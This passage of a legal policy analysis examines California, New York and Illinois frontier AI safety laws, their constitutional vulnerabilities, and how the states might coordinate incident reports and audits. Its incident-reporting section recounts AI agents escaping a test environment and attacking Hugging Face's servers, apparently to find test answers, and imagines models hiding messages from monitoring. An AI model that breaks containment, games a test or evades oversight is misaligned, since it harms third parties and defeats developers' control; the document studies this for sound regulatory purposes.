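The timing is consistent with federal pressure pushing states together. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Hochul persuaded legislators to adopt California's text and signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's executive order. She announced the law as a common benchmark for the leading technology states at a time when the federal government was lagging behind.

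Her reason, however, was federal inaction, not fear of preemption. She also had to decide on the bill by the end of the year, which is a simpler explanation for the timing. Pritzker sounded even less worried about losing state authority. He called for a similar federal law when he signed the Illinois law in July 2026, a month after the Great American AI Act draft had proposed to displace it.

States had little to gain by aligning their laws, because neither the moratorium nor the later measures promised to spare states that did. The executive order threatened states with lawsuits and lost grants but offered no model text they could adopt to avoid either. The FRONTIER Act would preempt a state's law even if that law copied California's word for word.

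Massachusetts is the clearest evidence that the threat of preemption did not restrain anyone. Its Senate voted to require outside evaluations on 24 July 2026, the day after Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill that would forbid states to do so. The three laws are similar less because of pressure from Washington than because governors and companies preferred a text that had already passed California's legislature.

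The states' influence on Congress is much easier to document. Bullock found that parts of the June draft repeated SB 53 almost verbatim, and *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that the draft would "nationalize the model that is being hammered out in the states". For the July bill, the sponsors borrowed two more provisions that the June draft lacked and that the laws of New York and Illinois contain. One creates a registration scheme, and the other counts a model deceiving its developer as a critical safety incident.

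## Constitutional challenges to state frontier AI rules

A court can block a state law even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject. A developer, a trade group or the Justice Department could argue that a frontier AI law burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak. A judge who agreed could strike down the law, remove one section, or interpret it more narrowly than its wording suggests. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, so the best guides to how a challenge would go are rulings on other subjects, including pork and carbon emissions.

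### Discrimination and excessive burdens

The Supreme Court has long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a panel of appellate lawyers explains the doctrine and applies it to state AI laws. The firm has taken a side in the dispute. Writing for it, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills impose costs outside the state that far outweigh any local benefit.

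Most clearly, a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses. New Jersey could not close its landfills to out-of-state rubbish, and Hawaii could not reserve a tax break for liquor made from Hawaiian crops. The frontier laws look safe on this point because they cover developers based on computing power and revenue, wherever the developer is located. New York's law falls mostly on companies from elsewhere, but that alone does not make it discriminatory. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court let Maryland ban oil producers from running petrol stations, even though the state had no producers of its own.

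A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have required building a packing plant for about $200,000. The Court ruled for the grower and held that a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

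Judges rarely find the burden excessive. Paul Mezzina, a lawyer on the a16z panel, thinks they look for extreme cases, such as Iowa's ban on 65-foot lorry trailers. Neighbouring states allowed these trailers, so hauliers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads to smaller vehicles at the border. The Court did not believe the ban made Iowa's roads safer.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, has argued on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, *Notice & Comment*, that AI rules impose an unusually heavy burden. A farmer can build separate pens to meet California's rules on pigs, but training a second frontier model for one state is a billion-dollar undertaking. This is a good argument against a state rule that would require changes to the model itself, such as the release ban that New York dropped. It is weak against the three enacted laws, because developers can comply with them without retraining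 a model.

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* takes the opposite view, that differences between state AI laws are not in themselves an unconstitutional burden, and points out that online companies already adapt their services to each state's rules. This applies to a chatbot's settings but less to a developer's safety testing, which covers one model for the whole country. Defending the current laws doesn't require showing that developers can adapt to each state, since one published document can serve every state.

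A *Pike* challenge to the current laws would probably fail. Nobody has shown that disclosure prevents catastrophes, so the laws' benefits are uncertain, but the paperwork costs little compared with $500 million in revenue. The Massachusetts proposal would be easier to challenge because its frequent outside evaluations would cost more and could delay releases.

### Conduct beyond the state's borders

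*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruelly small spaces. Most of the pork came from other states, and producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has practical effects elsewhere.

The justices disagreed about *Pike*. Four saw no substantial burden, because producers could keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. The other five thought the producers had plausibly alleged one, but California still won because one of the five believed that judges cannot weigh a moral benefit against an economic cost. Mezzina notes that lower courts must now decide whether to follow the four justices' reasoning, which may be controlling even though a majority disagreed with it.

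The decision did not settle whether a state may directly regulate conduct elsewhere. Mezzina contrasts California's law, which regulated sales within California, with a hypothetical law against raising pigs inhumanely in Iowa if the pork later reaches California. The Court acknowledged that questions remain "about where one State's authority ends and another's begins", in a passage quoted in American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*. It suggested that a state might exceed its authority by regulating wholly out-of-state conduct that does no harm within its borders.

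SB 53 is open to this objection because its duties do not depend on a sale in California. Read literally, it would require a company with all its staff and servers in Texas to follow a published framework and send California summaries of risks from a model it uses only in-house. The company could not avoid these duties by refusing Californian customers, an option that four justices said the pork producers had.

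California would have two good replies. Many frontier developers are based in the state, which can regulate what companies do there. And a model in Texas could harm Californians, for instance by escaping control and attacking a hospital's computers in Los Angeles. The Foundation for Economic Education considers SB 53 and the RAISE Act especially open to challenge, partly because the protection they give each state's own residents is "diffuse at best". But a state still has an interest in preventing a disaster that would also hurt other states.

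If a court still had constitutional concerns about SB 53, it would be more likely to narrow the law than to strike it down. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on the panel, observes that courts can read a broadly worded law as covering only products sold or used in the state. California courts already presume that state laws do not apply to conduct outside California unless the legislature clearly intended them to. A narrowed SB 53 would still cover developers based in California and models available to Californians, which is nearly everything it covers now.

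New York's law avoids much of this problem because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state, which excludes the Texas company's in-house model. Once a model is available to New Yorkers, the law also affects how its developer tests it in San Francisco, but the Constitution probably permits that side effect after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*.

The New York wording works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the 1990s a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult content because publishers could not tell where their readers were. Judges became more accepting of such laws as companies learned to locate their users. A developer that runs its own chatbot can block New Yorkers, but one that has released a model's weights cannot stop others from deploying the model there. Mezzina expects courts to ask whether the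 developer directed its conduct at the state. A large company with customers in New York would struggle to show that it had not.

### When a state can compel disclosure

The First Amendment is probably the greater threat to the frontier laws, because they work mainly by requiring companies to disclose information. The amendment also protects the right not to speak, and companies have that right too. Courts are more lenient toward disclosure requirements when the speech is commercial, such as advertising or product labels.

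The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have extended the test to other purposes, such as public health.

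*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that leniency. California had required pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post notices about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notices described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a state law that required large social media companies to tell the Attorney General whether and how their own policies defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state would publish their answers. The court held that this requirement went beyond commercial speech because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law is narrowly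 tailored to a compelling interest, and found that the reporting rules would probably fail.

The Ninth Circuit's newest ruling on compelled disclosure, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, concerned two California climate laws. The first requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and, later, those of their suppliers and customers. The second requires companies with over $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025) argued that both laws should face strict scrutiny.

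On 9 November 2026 a divided panel agreed only in part. It let the state require companies to report their own emissions, and compared those reports to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The judges applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies that found mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. They did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

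The panel found the other two requirements probably unconstitutional. It considered emissions by suppliers and customers too remote from the reporting company's own business. The risk reports required predictions about future laws and lawsuits, and judgments about how climate change should influence a company's strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw these as value-laden opinions on a contested subject, given within a framework set by the state. The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court must still decide whether the valid part of the emissions law can survive without the rest.

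### Applying the speech cases to frontier laws

Of the disclosures, published frontier AI frameworks are the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Like the climate-risk reports, a framework addresses uncertain future events under headings the state chose. A developer that considers AI catastrophe far-fetched could argue that California is making it treat a political controversy as settled fact.

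The state could reply that a framework describes the company's own product and practices. SB 53 doesn't dictate the framework's conclusions, so a sceptical developer can write that it expects no catastrophic harm. The developer must also follow its framework, which makes the framework more like a factory's safety plan than an opinion about public policy. This defence is reasonable but weaker for models used only in-house, because no customer relies on what the company publishes about them. The requirement would probably fail under strict scrutiny, so the outcome could depend on which test the court applies.

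In the climate case, the court said that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of compelling speech about them. The same reasoning would favour mandatory safety measures over disclosure for AI. But rules that change how a developer builds its model burden interstate commerce more heavily, and companies fought such rules in SB 1047. A state that chose safety mandates to reduce its First Amendment risk could therefore increase its risk under the Commerce Clause.

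Transparency reports are less vulnerable to constitutional challenge. A model's release date, intended uses and restrictions are facts about a product, much like those on a label. The risk summaries that large developers add mix facts with judgment. A company can report as fact which tests it ran, what they found and whether outsiders took part. Its view of how much danger the results show is closer to the climate-risk reports, and a court could strike down the requirement to give that view and leave the rest in place.

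Confidential incident reports are the least vulnerable to constitutional challenge. They describe past events in the company's own operations, and the public never sees them, so they can't be mistaken for the company's contribution to a debate. They require judgment mainly in deciding whether a model's deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The regular summaries of in-house risk are also confidential, but they are somewhat more vulnerable because they are more predictive.

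A state reporting requirement can be unconstitutional even if the state promises to keep the reports confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities privately give the state the names of their major donors. The ruling was based on donors' freedom of association, which AI incidents do not involve. But California had also weakened its case by accidentally putting nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. States that collect incident reports therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to store them securely.

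### Lawsuits over other state AI laws

The case most relevant to transparency reports is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later. If the court lets California require the summaries, SB 53's factual disclosures will look safer from challenge. A ruling for xAI would give challengers a precedent involving an AI developer.

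The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force won its first case in Colorado, against a law on discrimination by AI systems. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, xAI sued on 9 April 2026 and the department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had repealed the law by July.

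This was a victory for xAI, but other states can learn little from it about their own laws. Colorado backed down before any court had fully considered the constitutional arguments, and its politicians already had doubts about the law. The department also relied on a private company to bring the case, and the Washington Legal Foundation expects the department to have more difficulty when it sues alone.

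The department has also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. It filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's views, without becoming a party to the case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). In August 2026, a judge was still considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The Minnesota law restricts a harmful use of AI, so a ruling on it may have little bearing on safety disclosure rules.

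The frontier laws may have escaped challenge because the companies with the best grounds to sue have little reason to do so. Several of them supported the laws or lobbied other states to copy them, and most already published something similar to what the laws require. The New York and Illinois laws are also not yet in force. A fine or a demanding audit could quickly give a company reason to sue. Thierer has urged Congress not to wait for courts to decide which state laws are valid, and litigation is indeed slow and settles one law at a time.

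### Whether coordination changes the odds

Matching rules would help states defend against a *Pike* challenge. Iowa's trailer ban was costly because it differed from its neighbours' rules, and hauliers would not have had to unload at the border if the whole Midwest had set the same limit. A developer that can send one incident report to three states has a weaker complaint than one that must prepare three different reports. Each extra registration or audit that a state requires makes the complaint stronger.

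Uniformity helps much less against the other objections. If California has no authority over a model kept in Texas, it does not gain that authority when New York and Illinois adopt the same rule. Speech is still compelled when several states require it, though a single shared form would make it harder to argue that the requirement is unduly burdensome.

States that use the same text also share its legal defects, but a ruling against one state's law would not invalidate the other two. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits. The appeals court that covers New York upheld calorie counts on restaurant menus in 2009 under the lenient *Zauderer* test, so it might accept frameworks that the Ninth Circuit rejected. Developers would then still have to publish their frameworks to comply with New York's law, and Californians could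 read them too.

A joint agency would also raise questions about whether legislatures can delegate their power to it, as *Wertz* showed, and whether Congress must consent. Congress can authorise state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause, and the Supreme Court rejected a Commerce Clause objection for that reason in the 1985 case about matching bank laws in Massachusetts and Connecticut. A federal law consenting to a frontier AI compact could remove the same objection if it clearly authorised the states' rules. It could not cure a First Amendment violation, because Congress cannot waive a company's right to free speech.

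## Reporting one incident to several states

Incident reporting should be the easiest duty in the frontier laws for states to coordinate. Courts are less likely to strike it down than the other disclosures, and California, New York and Illinois describe a reportable event in the same words. But from January 2027, a developer will have to report a single incident to four offices across the three states, and only New York has clear power to pass a report on to another state.

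### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the other two states copied the list:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
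- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The item on deception covers a warning sign, but all the others require harm to have happened already. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would not have to file an incident report until the theft led to an injury. The whistleblower part of the same California statute uses a broader definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes property damage.

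The reporting duty also covers only frontier models. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents with smaller models, and New York does neither. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that computing power is a poor measure of the danger from AI agents, which act on their own and use other software. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They add that a developer may never learn what goes wrong with a model after releasing its weights, so they want the companies that deploy models to report incidents as well.

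### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

The three states' reporting forms must cover the same facts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's in-house use of a model. One form could therefore serve all three states.

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Latham & Watkins call the Illinois deadline consistent with New York's, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives two starting points, a reasonable belief or a "determination", and doesn't specify which one prevails.

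Counting from the earlier date makes New York's reference to a determination redundant, because a company would not determine that an incident had occurred without reasonably believing it had. The reference to a reasonable belief becomes redundant if the later date counts, and a company could then postpone its deadline by postponing its decision. The earlier date fits the purpose of the law better, and New York's office could confirm by regulation that it applies.

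When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require a warning within 24 hours. The warning goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police, so one call might satisfy all three laws. The rule applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

Incident reports are exempt from each state's public-records law. Each state will later release an annual summary with anonymised totals for its governor and legislators. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Because each state will count separately and without names, readers will not be able to tell whether three reported incidents were the same one.

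### A safety test that reached a real company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off safeguards that would normally block hacking, as Narayan explains in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026). Hundreds of AI agents got out of the test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. The broadcaster KQED reported that the models included one that OpenAI had not released.

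Only California's law was in force. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a state hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The statute clearly supports Snow on two of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but nobody is known to have been hurt, so the event was not a reportable loss of control. For the same reason, it could not count as an incident involving model weights, regardless of what the agents accessed.

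The statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one way a catastrophic risk can arise. But this break-in fell far below the statute's thresholds for casualties and property damage, so it is hard to describe as that risk materialising, even though it caused some harm.

Whether the incident counts as deception is the hardest question. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found an unintended way to communicate. A regulator might see that as deceiving the developer or as exploiting an oversight. The exception for tests does not clearly apply, because OpenAI designed this test to elicit hacking, not evasion of its own monitoring. The state would also have to find that the agents' methods showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and a coordinated attack on a real company is decent evidence of that.

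New York and Illinois would have applied the same wording as California, so OpenAI most likely would have had nothing to report there either. But neither state has to follow California's interpretation.

Suppose a similar event happens in 2027 and does involve deception. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February, engineers find records of models hiding messages from the company's monitoring during a break-in. At 9 a.m. on Friday, an internal review concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

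| State | Who must receive the report | Deadline if Monday's records were enough | Deadline if the period starts on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 February | Saturday 20 February |
| New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | Monday 8 February, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | Not available, if Monday's records supported a reasonable belief |

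If the engineers had also discovered on Monday morning that the models were interfering with a hospital's equipment, they would have had until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to warn an appropriate authority. A cautious company would send everything to all four offices by Thursday morning. The different deadlines would then cause it little trouble, and deciding whether the event was reportable would be harder.

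A deadline that starts with discovery also doesn't cover incidents that nobody notices. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers found similar incidents of their own that they had previously missed. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances "undetected for months". Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but no state sets a standard for how thoroughly they must look for them.

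Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI also asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In his order, Newsom asked officials for advice on extending the definition to more loss-of-control incidents. That would improve the law, but if California made the change alone, the three states would no longer share the definition that makes joint reporting practical.

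### What California received in its first year

California has a confidential portal where developers and the public can report incidents, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have published how many incidents have been reported there. The official listing in California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows that the first annual report is due on 1 January 2027 and has not yet been recorded as filed.

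The public knows of one prominent event that officials said the law did not cover, and knows nothing about any incidents it does cover. The January report may not add much. The law covers few companies, so even anonymised details could identify one, and the state must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security. A total of zero would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition was too narrow, or that companies missed or withheld incidents.

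*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi, 2026), lists getting the government enough information on serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. Better reports alone would not be enough. State laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). A developer could file a short, accurate report on time and then let the system logs expire.

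### Fifty data-breach laws

States have faced a similar reporting problem with data breaches. California's data-breach law, the first in the country, took effect in July 2003 and required companies to notify residents when someone obtained certain unencrypted personal data about them. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first notified roughly 35,000 Californians, because only California required notice. After officials in other states protested, it notified roughly 110,000 more people.

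The ChoicePoint case showed other legislatures the advantage of having a breach notification law, and most states passed one within a few years. The last two, South Dakota and Alabama, did so in March 2018. They did not work from a shared text. South Dakota gave companies 60 days to notify residents, and Alabama gave them 45. South Dakota also required notice to its attorney general when a breach affected more than 250 residents, while Alabama set the threshold at 1,000.

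The other states' breach notification laws differ in similar ways. Only some cover medical or biometric data, and some excuse a company from sending notices if it finds no likely harm to the people affected. California had no fixed deadline for notices until January 2026, when a 30-day limit took effect. Congress has repeatedly considered national breach notification bills but has not passed a general one.

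Breach notification laws were widely adopted, but their wording differs from state to state. They still work tolerably because a company with customers everywhere can usually follow the shortest deadline and add paragraphs for particular states, at some cost in legal fees. AI developers could do the same with incident reports. But breach notices go to the people affected, who learn of the breach even if the laws differ, while AI incident reports go to officials in confidence, so a state that receives no report may never learn of the incident.

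### The 72-hour rule for insurers

Insurance regulators tried to write a common rule before their states diverged. New York's Department of Financial Services introduced a cybersecurity regulation in March 2017 that gave banks and insurers 72 hours to report certain incidents. That October, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted the same deadline in its Insurance Data Security Model Law. Under the model, an insurer must notify its home state's commissioner and the commissioner of any other state where the event affects at least 250 residents and meets further conditions.

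The US Treasury urged states to adopt the model quickly and recommended that Congress legislate if they did not produce uniform rules within five years. When that period ended in 2022, many states had not adopted the model, and Congress did not act. Roughly half the states, including Illinois, have now enacted a version. New York kept its own regulation, and California did not enact the model. Unlike the solvency rules, the model was not an accreditation requirement, so states could ignore it without risking their accreditation.

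Even the states that adopted the model changed its deadline. Many wrote "three business days" instead of 72 hours, Minnesota chose five business days, and Michigan chose ten. If an insurer confirms a breach at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the original wording requires it to report by 5 p.m. on Monday. A deadline of three business days gives it until Wednesday, and Michigan's gives it two weeks. Each change was harmless by itself, but together they defeated the purpose of a common deadline.

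The model law's confidentiality rules are more useful to copy. They let a commissioner share an insurer's documents with regulators in other states who agree in writing to keep them confidential, and they require the commissioner to protect confidential documents received from elsewhere. A state that enacts both rules can send and receive reports safely, but none of the frontier AI laws contains both.

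### One filing for many regulators

In NMLS, the mortgage licensing database, a company fills in one record and chooses the states where it wants a licence. Each state's regulator reviews the record, charges its own fee and makes its own decision. Licensed mortgage companies also use NMLS to file a quarterly report on their lending and finances, with the loan figures broken down by state.

States agreed on the forms before they aligned their licensing laws, and where requirements still differed, the system showed applicants which ones they had to meet. This is encouraging for frontier AI, where states already require developers to report the same facts.

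Another advantage of NMLS is that a company using it deals with each regulator directly. If a developer sent one AI incident report to California, New York and Illinois through a shared portal, each state would receive it as a filing under its own law, and that state's public-records exemption would apply. No state would need the power to forward the report to another. The states would have to agree on a portal and sign a contract requiring its operator to keep reports confidential, but none would need a new statute.

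### Sharing New York's reports with other states

Narayan, writing in Lawfare in September 2026, proposes instead that New York share the reports it receives with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The idea suits New York because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already exchanges confidential information with regulators elsewhere. The office opened its own online portal for developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

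New York's statute gives the office a sound legal basis for sharing incident reports with other states. The office can send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, considering factors such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate, and nothing limits this to New York agencies. It can also share the regular summaries of risk from in-house use. These may prove more valuable than the incident reports because developers must send them whether or not anyone has been hurt. Narayan stresses that some of the most serious risks may arise from models that companies have not released.

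Under Narayan's plan, New York could tell California about an incident, but it is unclear whether California or Illinois could share their incident reports with New York. Their laws let officials send these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which in context most likely means the state's own agencies. The Illinois law capitalises "State", which supports this reading. Neither provision mentions the in-house risk summaries.

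Confidentiality is a greater difficulty because New York's public-records exemption would not protect a copy held in Texas. Texas would need its own exemption, since a written promise of secrecy would not override a state's public-records statute. Letting officials read reports on screen without keeping copies would help, though some public-records laws also cover documents that an agency has a right to see but does not hold.

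Sharing reports through a financial platform such as NMLS would not automatically keep them confidential. Federal law protects the confidentiality of NMLS material when state and federal officials who oversee mortgages or financial services share it. New York's department oversees financial services, but California's Office of Emergency Services and Illinois's emergency management agency do not, and a court might doubt that the protection covers AI safety reports. New York could send reports to other states' banking regulators instead, but those officials would usually lack both the expertise and the authority to act on them.

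Developers may also object that New York has the weakest limits of the three states on sharing reports. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing on a report, while New York's office "may consider" them. The office could answer much of this objection by adopting the stricter wording in a written policy, which would not need a vote in the legislature.

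The plan would still be worth trying among a few states. New York could begin with California and Illinois, whose agencies already handle the same kind of report, and add others as they pass suitable exemptions. But the plan depends on New York's willingness to share, since no other state could require it to. It would also cover only what New York receives. An event like OpenAI's test in July would probably not reach the platform as an incident report, because that test probably did not meet the definition.

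### What a common system needs

California, New York and Illinois could set up most of a common reporting system without new legislation. Sharing reports in both directions and bringing in other states would require statutes.

| Part of the system | What agencies can do now | What needs a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| One form | Agree on the same questions and a shared case number | Nothing |
| One deadline | Publish the same guidance on when the period starts | A binding 72-hour limit in California |
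| One definition | Publish joint guidance with worked examples | Changes to the four kinds of incident |
| Secure channel | Accept one submission sent to all three states; New York can also forward reports | Clear power for California and Illinois to share with other states |
| Public-records exemptions | Rely on existing exemptions for reports filed directly with each state | Protection for reports received from elsewhere, and exemptions in states without a frontier law |

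The form should ask for slightly more than the statutes require. A shared case number would keep the states from counting one incident three times in their annual summaries. The form could also ask whether the developer has preserved its logs, which would address part of the gap LaRoche identified. Answers to the extra questions would be voluntary in California and Illinois, but New York's office could require them by regulation.

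Agreeing on when the reporting period begins matters more than agreeing on its length. The three agencies could agree that it begins when staff responsible for safety have evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe an incident has occurred, even if the internal review is unfinished. Early reports would sometimes be wrong, but all three laws let developers amend them. Guidance would not bind developers or courts in California and Illinois, though a company that followed it would have a good defence.

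Joint guidance on the definition could settle whether agents that use an unintended channel have deceived their developer. It could not make a harmless escape reportable, because the statutes cover a loss of control only if it causes injury. Each state would have to amend its statute to change that. If the amendments took effect only once all three legislatures had passed them, officials could go without reports of the very events that prompted the change. It may be better for California to act first and publish wording that the other states can copy, and for its agency to invite voluntary reports of harmless escapes in the meantime.

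Amendments on sharing could be short. California and Illinois would add other states' responsible agencies to their lists of recipients, and both states and New York would copy the NAIC model's provision for protecting the information they receive. New York should also correct the faulty cross-reference in its exemption for risk summaries before sharing any of them.

Officials also need a way to warn people without releasing a confidential report. If a model is exploiting a flaw in common software, hospitals and city governments need to know about the flaw but rarely need the name of the model's developer. California's cyber centre already takes part in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which state and local governments use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. A short warning sent through that network could reach states with no frontier AI law, while the full report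 stayed with agencies with the power to keep it confidential.

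## Safety tests and audits that several states accept

Tests and audits can catch problems earlier than incident reports, which reach officials after something has gone wrong. But the states have agreed on much less about tests and audits than about incident reporting.

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a compliance audit checks what its developer did. In a capability test, testers might ask the model to break into a copy of a company's network, or compare how far novices get with a laboratory procedure with and without its help. If the developer promised in its frontier AI framework to run that hacking test before every release, an auditor would look for records showing that staff ran it and added the promised safeguards if the model did too well. A company can therefore pass an audit by running a weak test, if that is all it promised, or fail because it didn't keep records,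 even if its model is harmless.

The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly require disclosure, and none specifies a test that every developer must run or a score at which a model counts as dangerous. Only Illinois requires an outside compliance audit, starting in 2028.

The Illinois audit closely resembles the one that LegiPlex's bill digest describes in California's vetoed SB 1047, including the requirement that a developer keep the unredacted report for five years after the model leaves service.

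### The Illinois audit, step by step

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. No state office approves the choice of auditor. The financial-interest rule clearly bars an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it also bars a firm that earns half its income from that developer.

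The auditor then gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are a sensible precaution against leaks, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to support a critical finding.

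The audit covers one section of the act, which contains the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of in-house risk and a ban on materially false statements. It leaves out incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection. Most of the audit is a check of records, but the ban on false statements also lets an auditor examine the substance of what a developer publishes. If a developer published a finding of low risk based on a test its staff knew was broken, the auditor would have to consider whether the statement was misleading.

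The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, which has detailed standards for company accounts. Nobody has yet established an equivalent for AI safety frameworks, so the first auditors will have to adapt general auditing standards.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It also assesses the company's internal controls, describes the audit's methods, and lists the people who did the work and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late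 2028 or 2029.

State officials can ask to see more, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the unredacted report. The Illinois drafters may have intended something similar, because the act's public-records exemption mentions unredacted reports in officials' possession. Under the act as written, though, another state relying on the Illinois audit might see only what the public sees, which is less information than states have when they accept an insurer's home-state examination.

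A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as for other violations of the act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies consider a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early.

### California will approve auditors before it requires audits

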